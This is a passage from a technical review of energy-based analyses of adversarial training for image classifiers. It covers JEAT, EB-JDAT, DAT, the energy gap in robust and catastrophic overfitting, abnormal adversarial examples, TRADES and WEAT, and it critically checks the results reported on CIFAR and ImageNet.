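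Their method, joint energy adversarial training (JEAT), carries the same idea into training. The attack climbs E(x,y) alone, and the loss becomes −log p(x\*,y), which adds a density term to the classification term. With a Langevin sample x̃ to estimate the effect of Z, the parameter gradient is

∇θ[E(x\*,y) − E(x\*)] + ∇θ[E(x\*) − E(x̃)] = ∇θ[E(x\*,y) − E(x̃)]

In JEAT's loss, the marginal energy of the attacked image cancels, so training lowers the joint energy of attacked images and raises the marginal energy of generated ones. Because these are different images, JEAT is a real hybrid of adversarial training and energy-based learning.

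Two scores measure the quality of the generated images. The Inception Score is higher when a separate classifier labels the images confidently and the labels are varied. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the features of generated and real images, and lower is better. On CIFAR-10, JEAT reached an Inception Score of 8.80 and an FID of 38.24, compared with 7.50 and 60.90 for an earlier robust classifier. JEAT was slightly better than JEM, which scored 8.66 and 38.40 in the same comparison.

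JEAT correctly classified 30.55% of test images under 20-step PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, compared with 6.11% for JEM. Its clean accuracy was 85.16%, down from JEM's 92.90%. The robustness gain is large for a generative classifier, but JEAT is still weak as a defence. Jiang and colleagues measured 55.08% accuracy for standard adversarial training under PGD, and only 28.43% for JEAT under AutoAttack. JEAT trains against a single-step attack, which may explain part of the gap.

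### The contrastive energy-based model

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability*, make a stronger claim. They describe adversarial training as biased maximum-likelihood training, with attacked images as the negative samples. Their model gives a density to any pair of objects through a similarity function f:

p(u,v) = exp f(u,v) / Z

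When u is an image and v is a class, f is the logit and the model is the same as JEM. When both are images, f is the inner product of their feature vectors, which extends the theory to training without labels.

Apart from the projection and the sign function, a PGD step contains the same push towards higher density as a Langevin step on the marginal energy, so Wang and colleagues treat PGD as a biased sampler of p(x). The bias arises because another term in the step pushes the image away from its true class, and the attack budget keeps the image near its starting point. This bias can outweigh the push towards higher density, as it does when FGSM raises the marginal energy.

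For the parameter update, they write the maximum-likelihood gradient for a real pair (x,y) and a model sample (x̂,ŷ), then add and subtract the logit f(x̂,y):

∇θf(x,y) − ∇θf(x̂,ŷ) = [∇θf(x,y) − ∇θf(x̂,y)] + [∇θf(x̂,y) − ∇θf(x̂,ŷ)]

The second bracket, averaged over predicted labels ŷ, equals ∇θ log p(y|x̂). If x̂ is an attacked image, following this gradient is standard adversarial training. Wang and colleagues call the first bracket, which standard adversarial training omits, the consistency gradient. They associate it with the penalty in TRADES that keeps predictions on clean and attacked images close.

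The algebra is correct, but the first bracket has the wrong sign for that interpretation. An update that follows it raises the true-class logit on the clean image and lowers it on the attacked image. The attack has usually already made the clean logit larger than the attacked one, so the update widens the difference that TRADES tries to close. The earlier three-class example, with logits (4, 1, 0) before the attack and (2, 5, 0) after it, shows the effect on the full gradient. Each entry is the weight with which an update pushes a logit up or down.

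| Update | Clean image, true class | Attacked image, true class | Attacked image, class 2 | Attacked image, class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, attacked image as negative sample | +1 | −0.047 | −0.947 | −0.006 |
| Standard adversarial training | 0 | +0.953 | −0.947 | −0.006 |

Maximum likelihood would make the attacked image less probable under every label, including the correct one, whereas adversarial training makes the correct label more probable, as a defence must. Leaving out the bracket therefore reverses the treatment of the attacked image's true class. This favours Zhu and colleagues' description, in which training should lower the joint energy of attacked images.

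In the same framework, replacing the model's samples in the maximum-likelihood gradient with real images gives the cross-entropy gradient used to train ordinary classifiers. Wang and colleagues conclude that ordinary training never explores negative samples, and that this makes its classifiers fragile and poor at generating images.

### What the contrastive model predicts about images

A targeted attack includes a term that lowers p(x). If the theory is right, removing this term should improve the generated images, and reversing its sign so that it raises p(x) should improve them further. Wang and colleagues tested this prediction on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

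| Sampling rule | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted attack | 9.26 | 56.72 |
| Langevin dynamics | 9.65 | 63.34 |
| Density term removed | 9.77 | 56.26 |
| Density term reversed | 9.80 | 55.91 |

The order is as predicted, but reversing the term raised the Inception Score by only 0.03 compared with removing it. The targeted attack already scored 9.26, while the published result for the same method was 7.5, even though Wang and colleagues used the same trained network from the earlier work to make the comparison fair. Details of the sampling procedure therefore changed the score more than the energy terms did. JEAT's main comparison also used the published 7.5, so the improvement to 8.80 cannot confidently be attributed to its training.

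The Inception Score also overrates these methods, because a sampler that increases a classifier's logits tends to produce images that other classifiers label confidently. Wang and colleagues' label-free version scored 9.61 on CIFAR-10, slightly above the 9.46 of DDPM, a diffusion model that generates images by removing noise in many steps. But its FID was 40.25, far worse than DDPM's 3.17. Wang and colleagues found that its images had realistic overall shapes with recurring local artefacts.

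### EB-JDAT

Newer methods train for classification, robustness and generation at once instead of hoping that one will bring the others. An early example is Korst and Asadulaev (2022), in *Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling*, who added adversarial training to JEM++, a more stable version of JEM, and used attacked images as starting points for Langevin sampling. Jiang and colleagues' EB-JDAT goes further and models clean images, attacked images and labels together:

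log p(x, x\*, y) = log p(y|x\*, x) + log p(x\*|x) + log p(x)

The first term is the usual robust cross-entropy. For the second, a five-step attack raises the joint energy within a perturbation budget of 8/255, and training then reduces the difference between the attacked and clean energies. The third is ordinary maximum likelihood, with Langevin samples as negatives. As in JEAT, training lowers the energy of attacked images relative to clean images and raises the energy of Langevin samples.

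Jiang and colleagues chose this design after comparing the energies of clean, attacked and generated images. In adversarially trained classifiers, the clean and attacked energies overlapped almost completely. In JEM and its successors, the generated energies were closer to the clean ones. They inferred that aligning all three would combine the strengths of both methods. The next table gives their average differences between clean and attacked energies on CIFAR-10. SADA-JEM, by Yang, Su and Ji, is also trained to have a smooth energy surface.

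| Training method | Mean energy difference | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.18 | 0.06% |
| JEM | 5.93 | 7.28% |
| SADA-JEM | 2.66 | 43.64% |
| Standard adversarial training | 1.46 | 55.08% |
| TRADES | 1.01 | 56.10% |
| EB-JDAT | 0.89 | 68.76% |

The last accuracy comes from the paper's main results for 20-step PGD, because the energy comparison lists EB-JDAT's AutoAttack figure of 66.12% instead. Robustness rises as the energy difference shrinks in all six rows. The size of the difference also depends on the scale of the logits. Dividing every logit by ten makes every energy difference ten times smaller without changing any predictions or the robust error. The pattern is a correlation among six trained networks and does not establish that a smaller difference makes a classifier robust.

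With a WideResNet-28-10 and no extra data, EB-JDAT correctly classified 90.37% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 66.12% under AutoAttack, compared with 55.52% under AutoAttack for the best of nine adversarial training methods in the same comparison. On CIFAR-100, its clean and AutoAttack accuracies were 68.32% and 35.57%. On a subset of 100 ImageNet classes at 64×64 pixels, a version built on JEM++ reached 63.02% and 32.40%. EB-JDAT generated images less well than the best hybrid model in the paper's comparison, with an FID of 27.42 on CIFAR-10 against 17.38.

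An ablation on CIFAR-10, also built on JEM++, separates the terms:

| Terms used | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust cross-entropy only | 88.95% | 62.96% | 173.53 |
| Plus attacked-energy term | 89.84% | 64.69% | 42.57 |
| Plus Langevin term | 90.37% | 64.61% | 39.67 |

The two energy terms added less than two points of robustness. Robust cross-entropy alone was already about seven points above the best rival method, so most of the advantage must come from other parts of the set-up. But adding the attacked-energy term greatly improved generation, cutting the FID by three quarters without any Langevin samples in training. This supports Zhu and colleagues' view that levelling the energy near the data produces generative ability. However, the first row is a weak baseline because that run collapsed at epoch 41 and the others did not.

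The robustness figures also need some caution because FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, had almost no effect, leaving accuracy at 90.52%, about the same as on clean images. An attack can fail because the gradients it follows are misleading, even if the classifier is not robust. Jiang and colleagues checked for misleading gradients and found evidence against them. Accuracy fell with larger budgets, to 2.29% at 32/255, and iterative attacks beat one-step attacks.

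### Adversarial training in place of Langevin sampling

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, use adversarial training twice in one objective, a method they call dual adversarial training (DAT). One part is the standard robust cross-entropy. The other trains the marginal energy to separate real images x from generated images x′, using the loss

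−log σ(−E(x)) − log(1 − σ(−E(x′)))

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. To make x′, the algorithm takes a photograph from outside the training distribution, picks a class, and follows the gradient down that class's joint energy with no limit on distance. Training then raises the marginal energy of the result. This is the treatment that energy-based learning gives its negative samples.

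The name "adversarial training" is still accurate for this part. If a classifier has only two answers, "real data" and "anything else", an attack on an image in the second group pushes it towards being classified as real, which lowers its energy. The attack and the energy-based sampler therefore move the image in the same direction. Their directions differ in ordinary classification, where the attack starts from a real image and pushes it towards being assigned a different class.

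Unlike maximum likelihood, the logistic function also reduces the influence of generated images whose energy is already high. Training raises the energy of a generated image with weight σ(−E(x′)), which approaches zero as the energy grows. A sample with an energy of 37, as in Knopov's collapsed runs, would have almost no influence. Yin and colleagues report no divergence in five runs on each of three data sets.

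In the next table, robust accuracy is the accuracy under AutoAttack. The ℓ2 budget is 0.5 for the CIFAR data sets and 3.0 for ImageNet at 256×256 pixels, except for ConvNeXt-L, which is trained and tested with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

| Data set and network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | Standard adversarial | 92.43% | 75.73% | 28.41 |
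| | DAT | 91.92% | 75.75% | 9.12 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | Standard adversarial | 72.16% | 47.78% | 23.59 |
| | DAT | 65.76% | 45.94% | 10.73 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Standard adversarial | 64.91% | 39.96% | 15.12 |
| | DAT | 61.31% | 39.96% | 6.87 |
| ImageNet, WideResNet-50-4 | Standard adversarial | 71.25% | 45.86% | 37.33 |
| | DAT | 64.45% | 45.84% | 6.23 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | Standard adversarial | 78.25% | 59.40% | 44.46 |
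| | DAT | 76.58% | 57.94% | 4.11 |

The generative term greatly improves the images with little or no loss of robustness, but it reduces clean accuracy, by nearly seven points for the WideResNet on ImageNet. With ℓ2 training, the ConvNeXt model reaches an FID of 3.29, about the same as the specialised image generator VAR-d16 (3.30), though the best generator in the paper's comparison reaches 1.73.

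DAT is still not maximum likelihood. Yin and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and capacity and a perfect search, the marginal energy would be zero on every possible real image and at least zero elsewhere. The logits on real images would equal log p(y|x), the same choice that makes the marginal energy uninformative for any classifier. The ideal model would therefore separate real images from unreal ones, but not common images from rare ones.

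The experiments also suggest that adversarial training helps generation by keeping the classifier's gradients under control. The gradients of the true-class logit with respect to the image stayed bounded with adversarial training, but grew by orders of magnitude when Yin and colleagues replaced the robust cross-entropy in the joint objective with the ordinary one. This agrees with a theoretical result that, under restrictive conditions, adversarial training penalises the sensitivity of the logits to the input. Smooth gradients would help any procedure that generates images by following them, so robust classifiers could generate well without having learned a density.

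### Does generative ability track robustness?

Robust classifiers generate far better images than ordinary ones, but among robust classifiers, greater robustness does not reliably bring better generation. Mirza and colleagues found in 2024 that an older, less robust model had stronger generative ability than newer, more robust ones. The standard adversarial rows in the table above show the same pattern on ImageNet, where the WideResNet is about six points more robust than the ResNet-50, yet its FID is more than twice as high. The ConvNeXt model is an extreme case, with 59.40% robust accuracy on ImageNet but no improvement in FID from generation. Yin and colleagues searched for the number of generation steps that gave the lowest FID and found that zero was best for this network, so its score of 44.46 is that of the unmodified starting photographs. These networks also differ in architecture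 and training recipe, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of robustness.

Experiments that vary one setting at a time point to a mild conflict. On CIFAR-10, raising the maximum number of search steps in DAT from 40 to 50 improved the FID from 9.12 to 7.57 and cut robust accuracy from 75.75% to 74.65%. Changing the weights of the two losses had a similar effect:

| Emphasis in training | Robust accuracy | FID |
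|---|---|---|
| Generation | 75.11% | 8.77 |
| Equal weights | 75.73% | 9.09 |
| Classification | 75.97% | 10.02 |

A model can also generate good images without being very robust. EGC, a classifier built on a diffusion model, has an FID of 6.05 on ImageNet but only 13.56% robust accuracy.

Energy-based training can produce some robustness by itself. Du and Mordatch (2019), in *Implicit Generation and Generalization in Energy-Based Models*, trained a class-conditional energy model on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples. It withstood ℓ∞ PGD attacks with budgets above 13/255 better than Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained classifier. But its clean accuracy was only 49.6%, and it adjusted each image with ten sampling steps before labelling it, which complicates the comparison.

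Generation scores are also a poor measure of the classifier itself, because they depend heavily on where sampling starts. Mirza and colleagues' robust classifier, WEAT, has an FID of 30.74 when sampling starts from a principal component analysis of the training images. Jiang and colleagues measured an FID of 177.92 for the same classifier from a different informed start. Its robust accuracy is 49.02% in both cases. In *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models*, Mirza and colleagues also report that robust classifiers struggle to produce images that are both good and varied.

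In their comparisons, Jiang et al. and Yin et al. report robust accuracy only on test images, so the results don't show whether a classifier that generates better images also has a smaller robust generalisation gap.

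## What happens to the energy gap when robustness stops generalising?

The energy gap is positive when an attack lowers an image's marginal energy and negative when the attack raises it. In standard adversarial training, the average gap on the training images stays near zero at first, then falls below zero when robust overfitting begins. In one-step training, the average gap rises sharply when catastrophic overfitting occurs.

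### The gap during training

Mirza and colleagues published the first of these curves in 2024. At every epoch of standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, they computed the mean of E(x) − E(x\*) over the training images and their attacked versions, and plotted it beside the robust error on test images. They divide the run into three phases. The clean and attacked energies are similar in the first two, but in the third the mean gap falls steeply while the robust test error rises. In 2025 Mirza and colleagues added CIFAR-100 and RS-FGSM, a method that takes a single FGSM step from a random point near the image.

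| Training method | Mean gap early in training | Mean gap later | Robustness on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | Near zero | Falls steeply, below zero | Declines gradually |
| TRADES | Near zero | Near zero | Holds almost steady |
| RS-FGSM | Near zero | Rises sharply, above zero | Collapses to zero |

The multi-step runs used a ResNet-18 trained for 100 epochs, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255. The one-step runs used a similar network, PreActResNet-18, trained for 50 epochs. Mirza and colleagues ran one-step training for longer than usual to see how the models would behave.

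Robust overfitting was mild in this set-up. Standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10 fell from 49.03% accuracy under 20-step PGD at its best checkpoint to 47.07% at its last, a loss of about two points, compared with about eight in Rice and colleagues' longer run. *ExGrad* (2026) also shows a pronounced decline after epoch 100. TRADES lost only 0.26 points in Mirza and colleagues' comparison. RS-FGSM ended with 0% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet, though it still classified 89.48% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly.

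The mean gap falls only slightly in absolute terms. The axis of the 2024 plot extends only to −0.6, whereas the training images had a mean marginal energy of −7.57 under a classifier trained the same way. The gaps also vary widely between training images, and a plot of them has an axis from −4 to 3. A mean near zero can therefore result from positive and negative gaps cancelling out.

### Why the gap turns negative in robust overfitting

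The loss identity from the first section explains the sign of the energy gap. The rise in loss under attack equals the rise in joint energy plus the energy gap. If an attack barely raises the loss, the other two terms must nearly cancel, so a rise in joint energy comes with a negative gap of nearly the same size.

This happens on training images that the classifier has fitted very well. Suppose such an image has the logits (12, 1, 0), with class 1 correct, and PGD changes them to (9, 2, 0). The joint energy rises by 3. The true class still dominates the sum inside the marginal energy, so the marginal energy rises by almost as much, and the gap is −2.999. The loss increases by only 0.001, so the attack fails despite the large change in both energies.

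The measurements fit this account. In the first epoch of standard adversarial training, most images had a high loss. By epoch 50, attacks were still strong only on images with high marginal energy, and by epoch 100 most attacked training images had a loss close to zero. The energies kept falling even after the classifier had fitted the images. When Mirza and colleagues grouped the training images by marginal energy at the end of the run, the lowest-energy groups had the most negative gaps and the weakest attacks.

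The mean gap should therefore fall whenever a classifier becomes very confident on its training images under attack. This happens during robust overfitting, as robust error on the training data keeps falling. Robust performance on test data also declines, but the gap curves don't measure this because they cover only training images. In these runs, the gap and test robustness start to fall at about the same time, but training loss and confidence also change then, so the timing cannot show that diverging energies cause the decline in test robustness.

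Another experiment in the 2024 paper bears on causation. Mirza and colleagues trained a robust classifier, ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by their marginal energy, and retrained the network from scratch without selected groups:

- Without the 6,500 correctly classified images of highest energy, robust error on test images rose about as much as it did without the 3,317 misclassified images.
- Without the 6,500 images of lowest energy, it changed less, much as it did when they removed correctly classified images at random.

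If the low-energy images, with their strongly negative gaps, were the main source of robust overfitting, removing them should have helped noticeably. The test is not conclusive, because a retrained network can assign equally low energies to other images, but its result fits poorly with the paper's suggestion that low-energy samples are the ones that tend to overfit. Mirza and colleagues base that suggestion partly on *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022), which they cite as evidence that some small-loss training images lead to robust overfitting. They point out that small-loss images also have low energy.

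Other explanations of robust overfitting are not based on energy. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) attributes it to memorised noise that distorts the decision boundary, and Wei and colleagues attribute it to changes in the features that the network uses for each class.

### The sign of the gap and its size

Both papers use the word "decrease" for two different things. Robust overfitting appears as a steep decrease in E(x) − E(x\*), meaning that the signed value drops below zero. But Mirza and colleagues also write that greater robustness goes with a decrease in the same quantity, by which they mean that its absolute value shrinks, as their plot of gaps approaching zero shows. Taken literally, the two statements would make a falling gap a sign of both overfitting and robustness.

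The same ambiguity appears in their CIFAR-100 comparison of TRADES with three related methods, where they take a "lower" gap as a sign of reduced robust overfitting. All four curves stay within a few hundredths of zero, so the differences between them are very small. In 2025 they write that methods which improve robustness reduce the "delta energy", their name for the gap, and again the claim makes sense only if it refers to the gap's absolute size.

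A training method that minimised the signed gap would push it further below zero, towards the values seen in robust overfitting. Shrinking the gap's absolute value instead would counteract both failures. But the absolute value alone does not distinguish an attack that fails on a confidently classified image from one that sends an image deep into the wrong class.

### Abnormal adversarial examples

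An attack is supposed to raise the loss. In one-step training it sometimes lowers it, because the gradient at the starting point is a poor guide to the loss a full step away. Lin, Yu and Liu (2024), in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, named the resulting inputs abnormal adversarial examples. If η is the random starting shift and δ the attack step, an example is abnormal when

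L(x + η, y) > L(x + η + δ, y)

Their comparison starts from the randomly shifted image, whereas Mirza and colleagues describe the comparison as one with the original image.

After catastrophic overfitting, almost all abnormal examples have a positive energy gap. If the loss falls while the gap is positive, then by the loss identity the joint energy must have fallen by more than the gap, so the attack has raised the logit of the correct class. The next table compares the fitted image from the robust-overfitting example with an invented abnormal example whose correct class is also class 1.

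| | Fitted image under PGD | Abnormal example under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Clean logits | (12, 1, 0) | (3, 1, 0) |
| Attacked logits | (9, 2, 0) | (8, 1, 0) |
| Change in joint energy | +3 | −5 |
| Energy gap | −2.999 | +4.831 |
| Change in loss | +0.001 | −0.169 |

In the second column, the FGSM perturbation gives the model information about the correct label. This matches the accuracy curves in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021). Around epoch 13 of one run, accuracy under FGSM suddenly rose on both training and test images, while accuracy under ten-step PGD dropped on the test images.

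Lin and colleagues counted abnormal examples during RS-FGSM training with a budget of 16/255. There were a few before robust accuracy collapsed. Their number rose 19-fold when the collapse began in epoch 9, and reached about 66 times the earlier level in epoch 10. Within epoch 9, robust accuracy fell from its peak to nearly zero in 18 parameter updates, while the number of abnormal examples rose from 0 to 70.

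Lin and colleagues explain the speed of the collapse as a vicious circle in which a slightly distorted classifier produces a few abnormal examples, and training on them distorts it further, so it produces more. Two observations support this. The attack's effect on the logits grew first for abnormal examples and only an epoch later for normal ones, and leaving the abnormal examples out of training delayed the collapse. It did not prevent the collapse, however, so training on abnormal examples cannot be the only cause.

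### Energy, number and loss at the collapse

Mirza and colleagues argue that the number of abnormal examples does not trigger catastrophic overfitting. They compared ordinary RS-FGSM with Lin and colleagues' modified version, which is designed to suppress abnormal examples. The number of abnormal examples grew steadily in both runs and was nearly the same. Only ordinary RS-FGSM collapsed, with just a slight extra increase in abnormal examples right before it did.

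Early in training, abnormal examples had low marginal energies and small losses, both measured on the original image. Just before the collapse, abnormal examples with high energies and large losses appeared. Some of these high-energy examples also appeared briefly near the end of the modified run, but training suppressed them. In standard adversarial training, which does not suffer catastrophic overfitting, abnormal examples occurred throughout but always had low energy.

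A third comparison used the high-energy attack of Beadini and Masi, which adds λ times the marginal energy to the loss the attacker maximises. With a small λ, one-step training collapsed even though it had produced far fewer abnormal examples beforehand. A suitably larger λ prevented the collapse.

This evidence counts strongly against the number of abnormal examples as the trigger, but it does not show whether their energy or their loss matters. Mirza and colleagues write that the energy of the examples "or their corresponding loss" plays the crucial role. Loss would be enough to explain the harmless cases. Cross-entropy cannot fall below zero, so an attack on an image with a loss of 0.001 can lower it by at most 0.001. Such an example meets the definition of abnormal, but the drop may be only a tiny fluctuation. When an image has a large loss, the attack can help the classifier substantially.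 Loss also has the advantage of depending only on the predictions, unlike energy.

High energy is not a reliable warning for every attack either. The runs with a larger λ did not collapse, yet they produced abnormal examples with both high energy and high loss. The same was true of TRADES and of guided adversarial training, whose attack maximises a margin between classes. These attacks maximise something other than the cross-entropy, so they unsurprisingly lower it sometimes. When Mirza and colleagues attacked the TRADES and guided models with the cross-entropy instead, the abnormal examples had low energy and low loss again.

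Mirza and colleagues conclude that a distorted decision boundary drives catastrophic overfitting and that abnormal examples are a symptom of the distortion. This partly contradicts the vicious circle, in which abnormal examples also cause distortion. The delayed collapse in Lin and colleagues' experiment suggests that both may be right, with training on these examples speeding up a distortion that something else starts. Mirza and colleagues base their conclusion on ruling out the number and energy of the examples as sufficient causes. They do not measure the shape of the boundary or change it in isolation.

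### The TRADES divergence in terms of energy

TRADES overfits far less than standard adversarial training, and its mean gap stays near zero. To explain this, Mirza and colleagues rewrite its penalty, the KL divergence between the clean and the attacked predictions. By definition,

KL = Σₖ p(k|x) [log p(k|x) − log p(k|x\*)]

The softmax formula gives log p(k|x) = −E(x,k) + E(x), and the same holds for x\*. Substituting both expressions turns the bracket into

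E(x\*,k) − E(x,k) + E(x) − E(x\*)

The last two terms do not depend on k, and the probabilities p(k|x) sum to one, so those terms come out of the sum unchanged:

KL = Eₖ[E(x\*,k) − E(x,k)] + E(x) − E(x\*)

Here Eₖ is the average over classes k, weighted by the clean prediction p(k|x). The first part is the average rise in joint energy, and the second is the energy gap.

The three-class example from the first section provides a numerical check. Its logits change from (4, 1, 0) to (2, 5, 0), and its clean probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The joint energies of the three classes change by +2, −4 and 0, and the average of these changes, weighted by the clean probabilities, is 1.686. Adding the gap of 0.989 gives a divergence of 2.675, which matches the value computed directly from the definition.

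The formula closely resembles the one for the rise in cross-entropy. That formula uses the joint energy of the true class alone, while this one averages over all the classes in proportion to the clean prediction. Early in training, when the predictions are nearly uniform, every class counts about equally. Later, when the classifier is confident and correct, the true class receives almost all the weight and the divergence is close to the rise in cross-entropy. With β = 1, the total TRADES loss is then

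L(x,y) + [L(x\*,y) − L(x,y)] = L(x\*,y)

Standard adversarial training, which overfits severely, minimises only L(x\*,y). With β = 6, a common setting, the TRADES loss is L(x\*,y) plus five times the rise in loss from the clean to the attacked image, so TRADES continues to penalise that rise.

### Does the identity explain the alignment?

Mirza and colleagues argue that TRADES aligns the two energies because the clean energy E(x) serves as a reference for the attacked energy E(x\*). The loss in standard adversarial training contains only the energies of the attacked image. E(x) does not affect the TRADES attack, because the clean image is fixed and its energy stays constant. E(x) can matter only when training updates the parameters, which changes both energies.

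However, the identity does not force the gap towards zero, because the divergence is the sum of two terms that can cancel each other. For example, if the clean logits are (4, 1, 0) and the attacked logits are (1, −2, −3), the predictions are identical and the divergence is zero. The energy gap is −3, but the average joint energy rises by 3 and cancels it, so TRADES does not penalise the gap.

It barely penalises the gaps typical of robust overfitting either. For the fitted image whose logits change from (12, 1, 0) to (9, 2, 0), the gap is −2.999 but the divergence is only 0.0009, which is negligible even when multiplied by six.

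Something else must therefore connect equal predictions with equal energies, possibly the tendency, described earlier, for the average logit to stay small. If that average is exactly zero, identical predictions on the clean and attacked images imply a gap of zero. Nearly identical predictions do not guarantee a small gap, as the fitted image shows, because a very confident classifier's logits can change greatly with almost no effect on its probabilities. TRADES may also keep the gap small by preventing the network from becoming that confident on its training images. The near-zero curve is an empirical finding that the identity, though exact, cannot explain alone.

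### Eight published robust models

The last comparison is between finished models rather than stages of one model's training. Mirza and colleagues took eight robust CIFAR-10 classifiers and plotted the signed changes in both energies for all test images. In models with higher AutoAttack accuracy, which ranged from 49.25% to 70.69%, the marginal energy gaps tended to be closer to zero and to vary less between images. Mirza and colleagues describe this as a smoother energy landscape around the data.

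The models differ in much besides their energy gaps, as the details on RobustBench show.

| Training method | AutoAttack accuracy | Architecture | Extra training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 49.25% | ResNet-50 | None |
| TRADES | 53.08% | WideResNet-34-10 | None |
| AWP | 56.17% | WideResNet-34-10 | None |
| MART | 56.29% | WideResNet-28-10 | Real |
| IKL | 57.09% | WideResNet-34-10 | None |
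| GAIR-RST | 59.64% | WideResNet-28-10 | Real |
| IKL | 67.73% | WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million synthetic |
| Better DM | 70.69% | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic |

AWP also perturbs the network's weights during training. MART treats misclassified images differently from the rest, and GAIR-RST weights some images more heavily than others. IKL uses a modified KL divergence, and Better DM combines TRADES with images from a diffusion model.

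Extra data is the most obvious confound. The two most robust models both used millions of synthetic images, and no other model exceeds 60% robust accuracy. The two IKL models come closest to isolating the effect of extra data, and the one trained with synthetic images is 10.64 points more robust, although its network has fewer layers. Extra data could improve robustness and separately make the classifier less confident on individual images, which would shrink the gaps even if robustness and gap size had no causal link. Network size is another confound, because the largest network is also the most robust.

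Smaller gaps in the TRADES, IKL and Better DM models may partly reflect their training objectives, which all penalise differences between clean and attacked predictions. Gap size also depends on the scale of the logits, so comparing raw gaps across eight separately trained networks assumes that their logits have similar scales.

The fairest comparison within the set is between TRADES, AWP and the first IKL model, which share an architecture and were trained without extra images. Their accuracies span only four points, and the TRADES model has a slightly smaller perturbation budget, 0.031 instead of 8/255 (about 0.0314). Three models are too few to establish a trend, and Mirza and colleagues support the wider correlation with a plot rather than a coefficient.

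The comparison also uses robust error on test images, not the robust generalisation gap. Neither the plot nor the leaderboard gives the models' robust error on their training data, so a model with small energy gaps might generalise its robustness better, or it might be more robust on both training and test images.

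## Does controlling the energy gap improve robustness on new data?

Changing the energies during training and measuring the effect on robustness is a stronger test of the energy explanation than tracking the gap. If diverging energies cause overfitting, keeping the energies of clean and attacked inputs close should improve robustness on new data, and by more than a similar method that ignores energy.

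Researchers have tried to control the energy gap in three ways. In 2024 Mirza and colleagues removed training images according to their energy, then weighted the loss by energy. In 2025 Mirza and colleagues directly penalised large changes in energy. This penalty reduces both kinds of overfitting, but a penalty that depends only on the class probabilities works about as well.

### Removing images by their energy

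As described earlier, Mirza and colleagues retrained a network without selected groups of CIFAR-10 training images. Where robust accuracy fell, clean accuracy rose.

| Images removed | Number | Robust accuracy on test images | Clean accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | 3,317 | Falls | Rises |
| Correctly classified, chosen at random | 3,317 | Little change | Little change |
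| Correctly classified, highest energy | 6,500 | Falls | Rises |
| Correctly classified, lowest energy | 6,500 | Little change | Little change |

They conclude that misclassified images matter for robustness because their energy is high, not because the classifier gets them wrong. Of the 3,317 misclassified images, 2,724 do have energy above −3.87, the threshold for the high-energy group. But it took 6,500 high-energy images to match the effect of the 3,317 misclassified ones, which suggests that each misclassified image mattered about twice as much.

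High energy is also associated with low confidence, because the marginal energy is roughly minus the largest logit. The high-energy images are therefore largely those that are difficult for the classifier. To separate energy from difficulty, the experiment would have to compare groups of images with the same loss but different energies.

### WEAT

Weighted Energy Adversarial Training (WEAT) builds on this result by multiplying each image's loss by

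w(x) = 1 / log(1 + exp(|E(x)|))

The weight w(x) is largest for images with energies near zero. It is roughly 1/|E(x)| for energies far from zero, so it falls slowly. An image at the high-energy threshold of −3.87 has a weight of 0.257, and one at the low-energy threshold of −11.48 has a weight of 0.087, about a third as much. The algorithm treats w(x) as a constant when it computes gradients, because otherwise the network could reduce its loss by making |E(x)| larger.

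The two versions of WEAT both use the TRADES attack. WEAT-NAT applies the weight to the whole TRADES loss. WEAT-ADV also replaces the cross-entropy on the clean image with the cross-entropy on the attacked one, giving the loss w(x)[L(x\*,y) + β·KL]. Mirza and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with a budget of 8/255. The figures are means of five runs, except for Tiny-ImageNet, which had one.

| Data set | TRADES: clean | TRADES: AutoAttack | WEAT-NAT: clean | WEAT-NAT: AutoAttack | WEAT-ADV: clean | WEAT-ADV: AutoAttack |
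|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.91% | 49.46% | 83.36% | 49.02% | 81.00% | 49.75% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.31% | 24.29% | 59.07% | 24.88% | 56.57% | 25.63% |
| SVHN | 89.09% | 48.13% | 88.65% | 48.61% | 87.66% | 49.60% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 49.15% | 17.24% | 52.73% | 17.35% | 49.54% | 18.45% |

WEAT-ADV is more robust than TRADES on all four data sets, by 0.29 to 1.47 points. Its clean accuracy is 1.91 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 1.43 points lower on SVHN, but slightly higher on the other two. WEAT-NAT mainly improves clean accuracy.

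In an ablation on CIFAR-100, WEAT-ADV's gain of 1.34 points came from three changes. Moving the cross-entropy to the attacked image raised AutoAttack accuracy from 24.29% to 24.59%, adding the energy weights raised it to 25.43%, and increasing β from 6 to 7 raised it to 25.63%. The energy weights therefore appeared to add 0.84 points, although the 24.59% comes from a single run.

### The effect of scaling down the loss

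WEAT's weights are mostly well below one, so they shrink the whole loss as well as changing the relative importance of images. The robust classifier in the removal experiment had a mean energy of −7.57, which corresponds to a weight of 0.13. Suppose every image had the same weight c. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, one parameter update would be

θ ← θ − η(c∇L + λθ) = θ − cη(∇L + (λ/c)θ)

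Shrinking the loss has the same effect as lowering the learning rate and strengthening the weight decay. If the loss were multiplied by c = 0.13, WEAT's weight decay of 0.0005 would act like one of almost 0.004.

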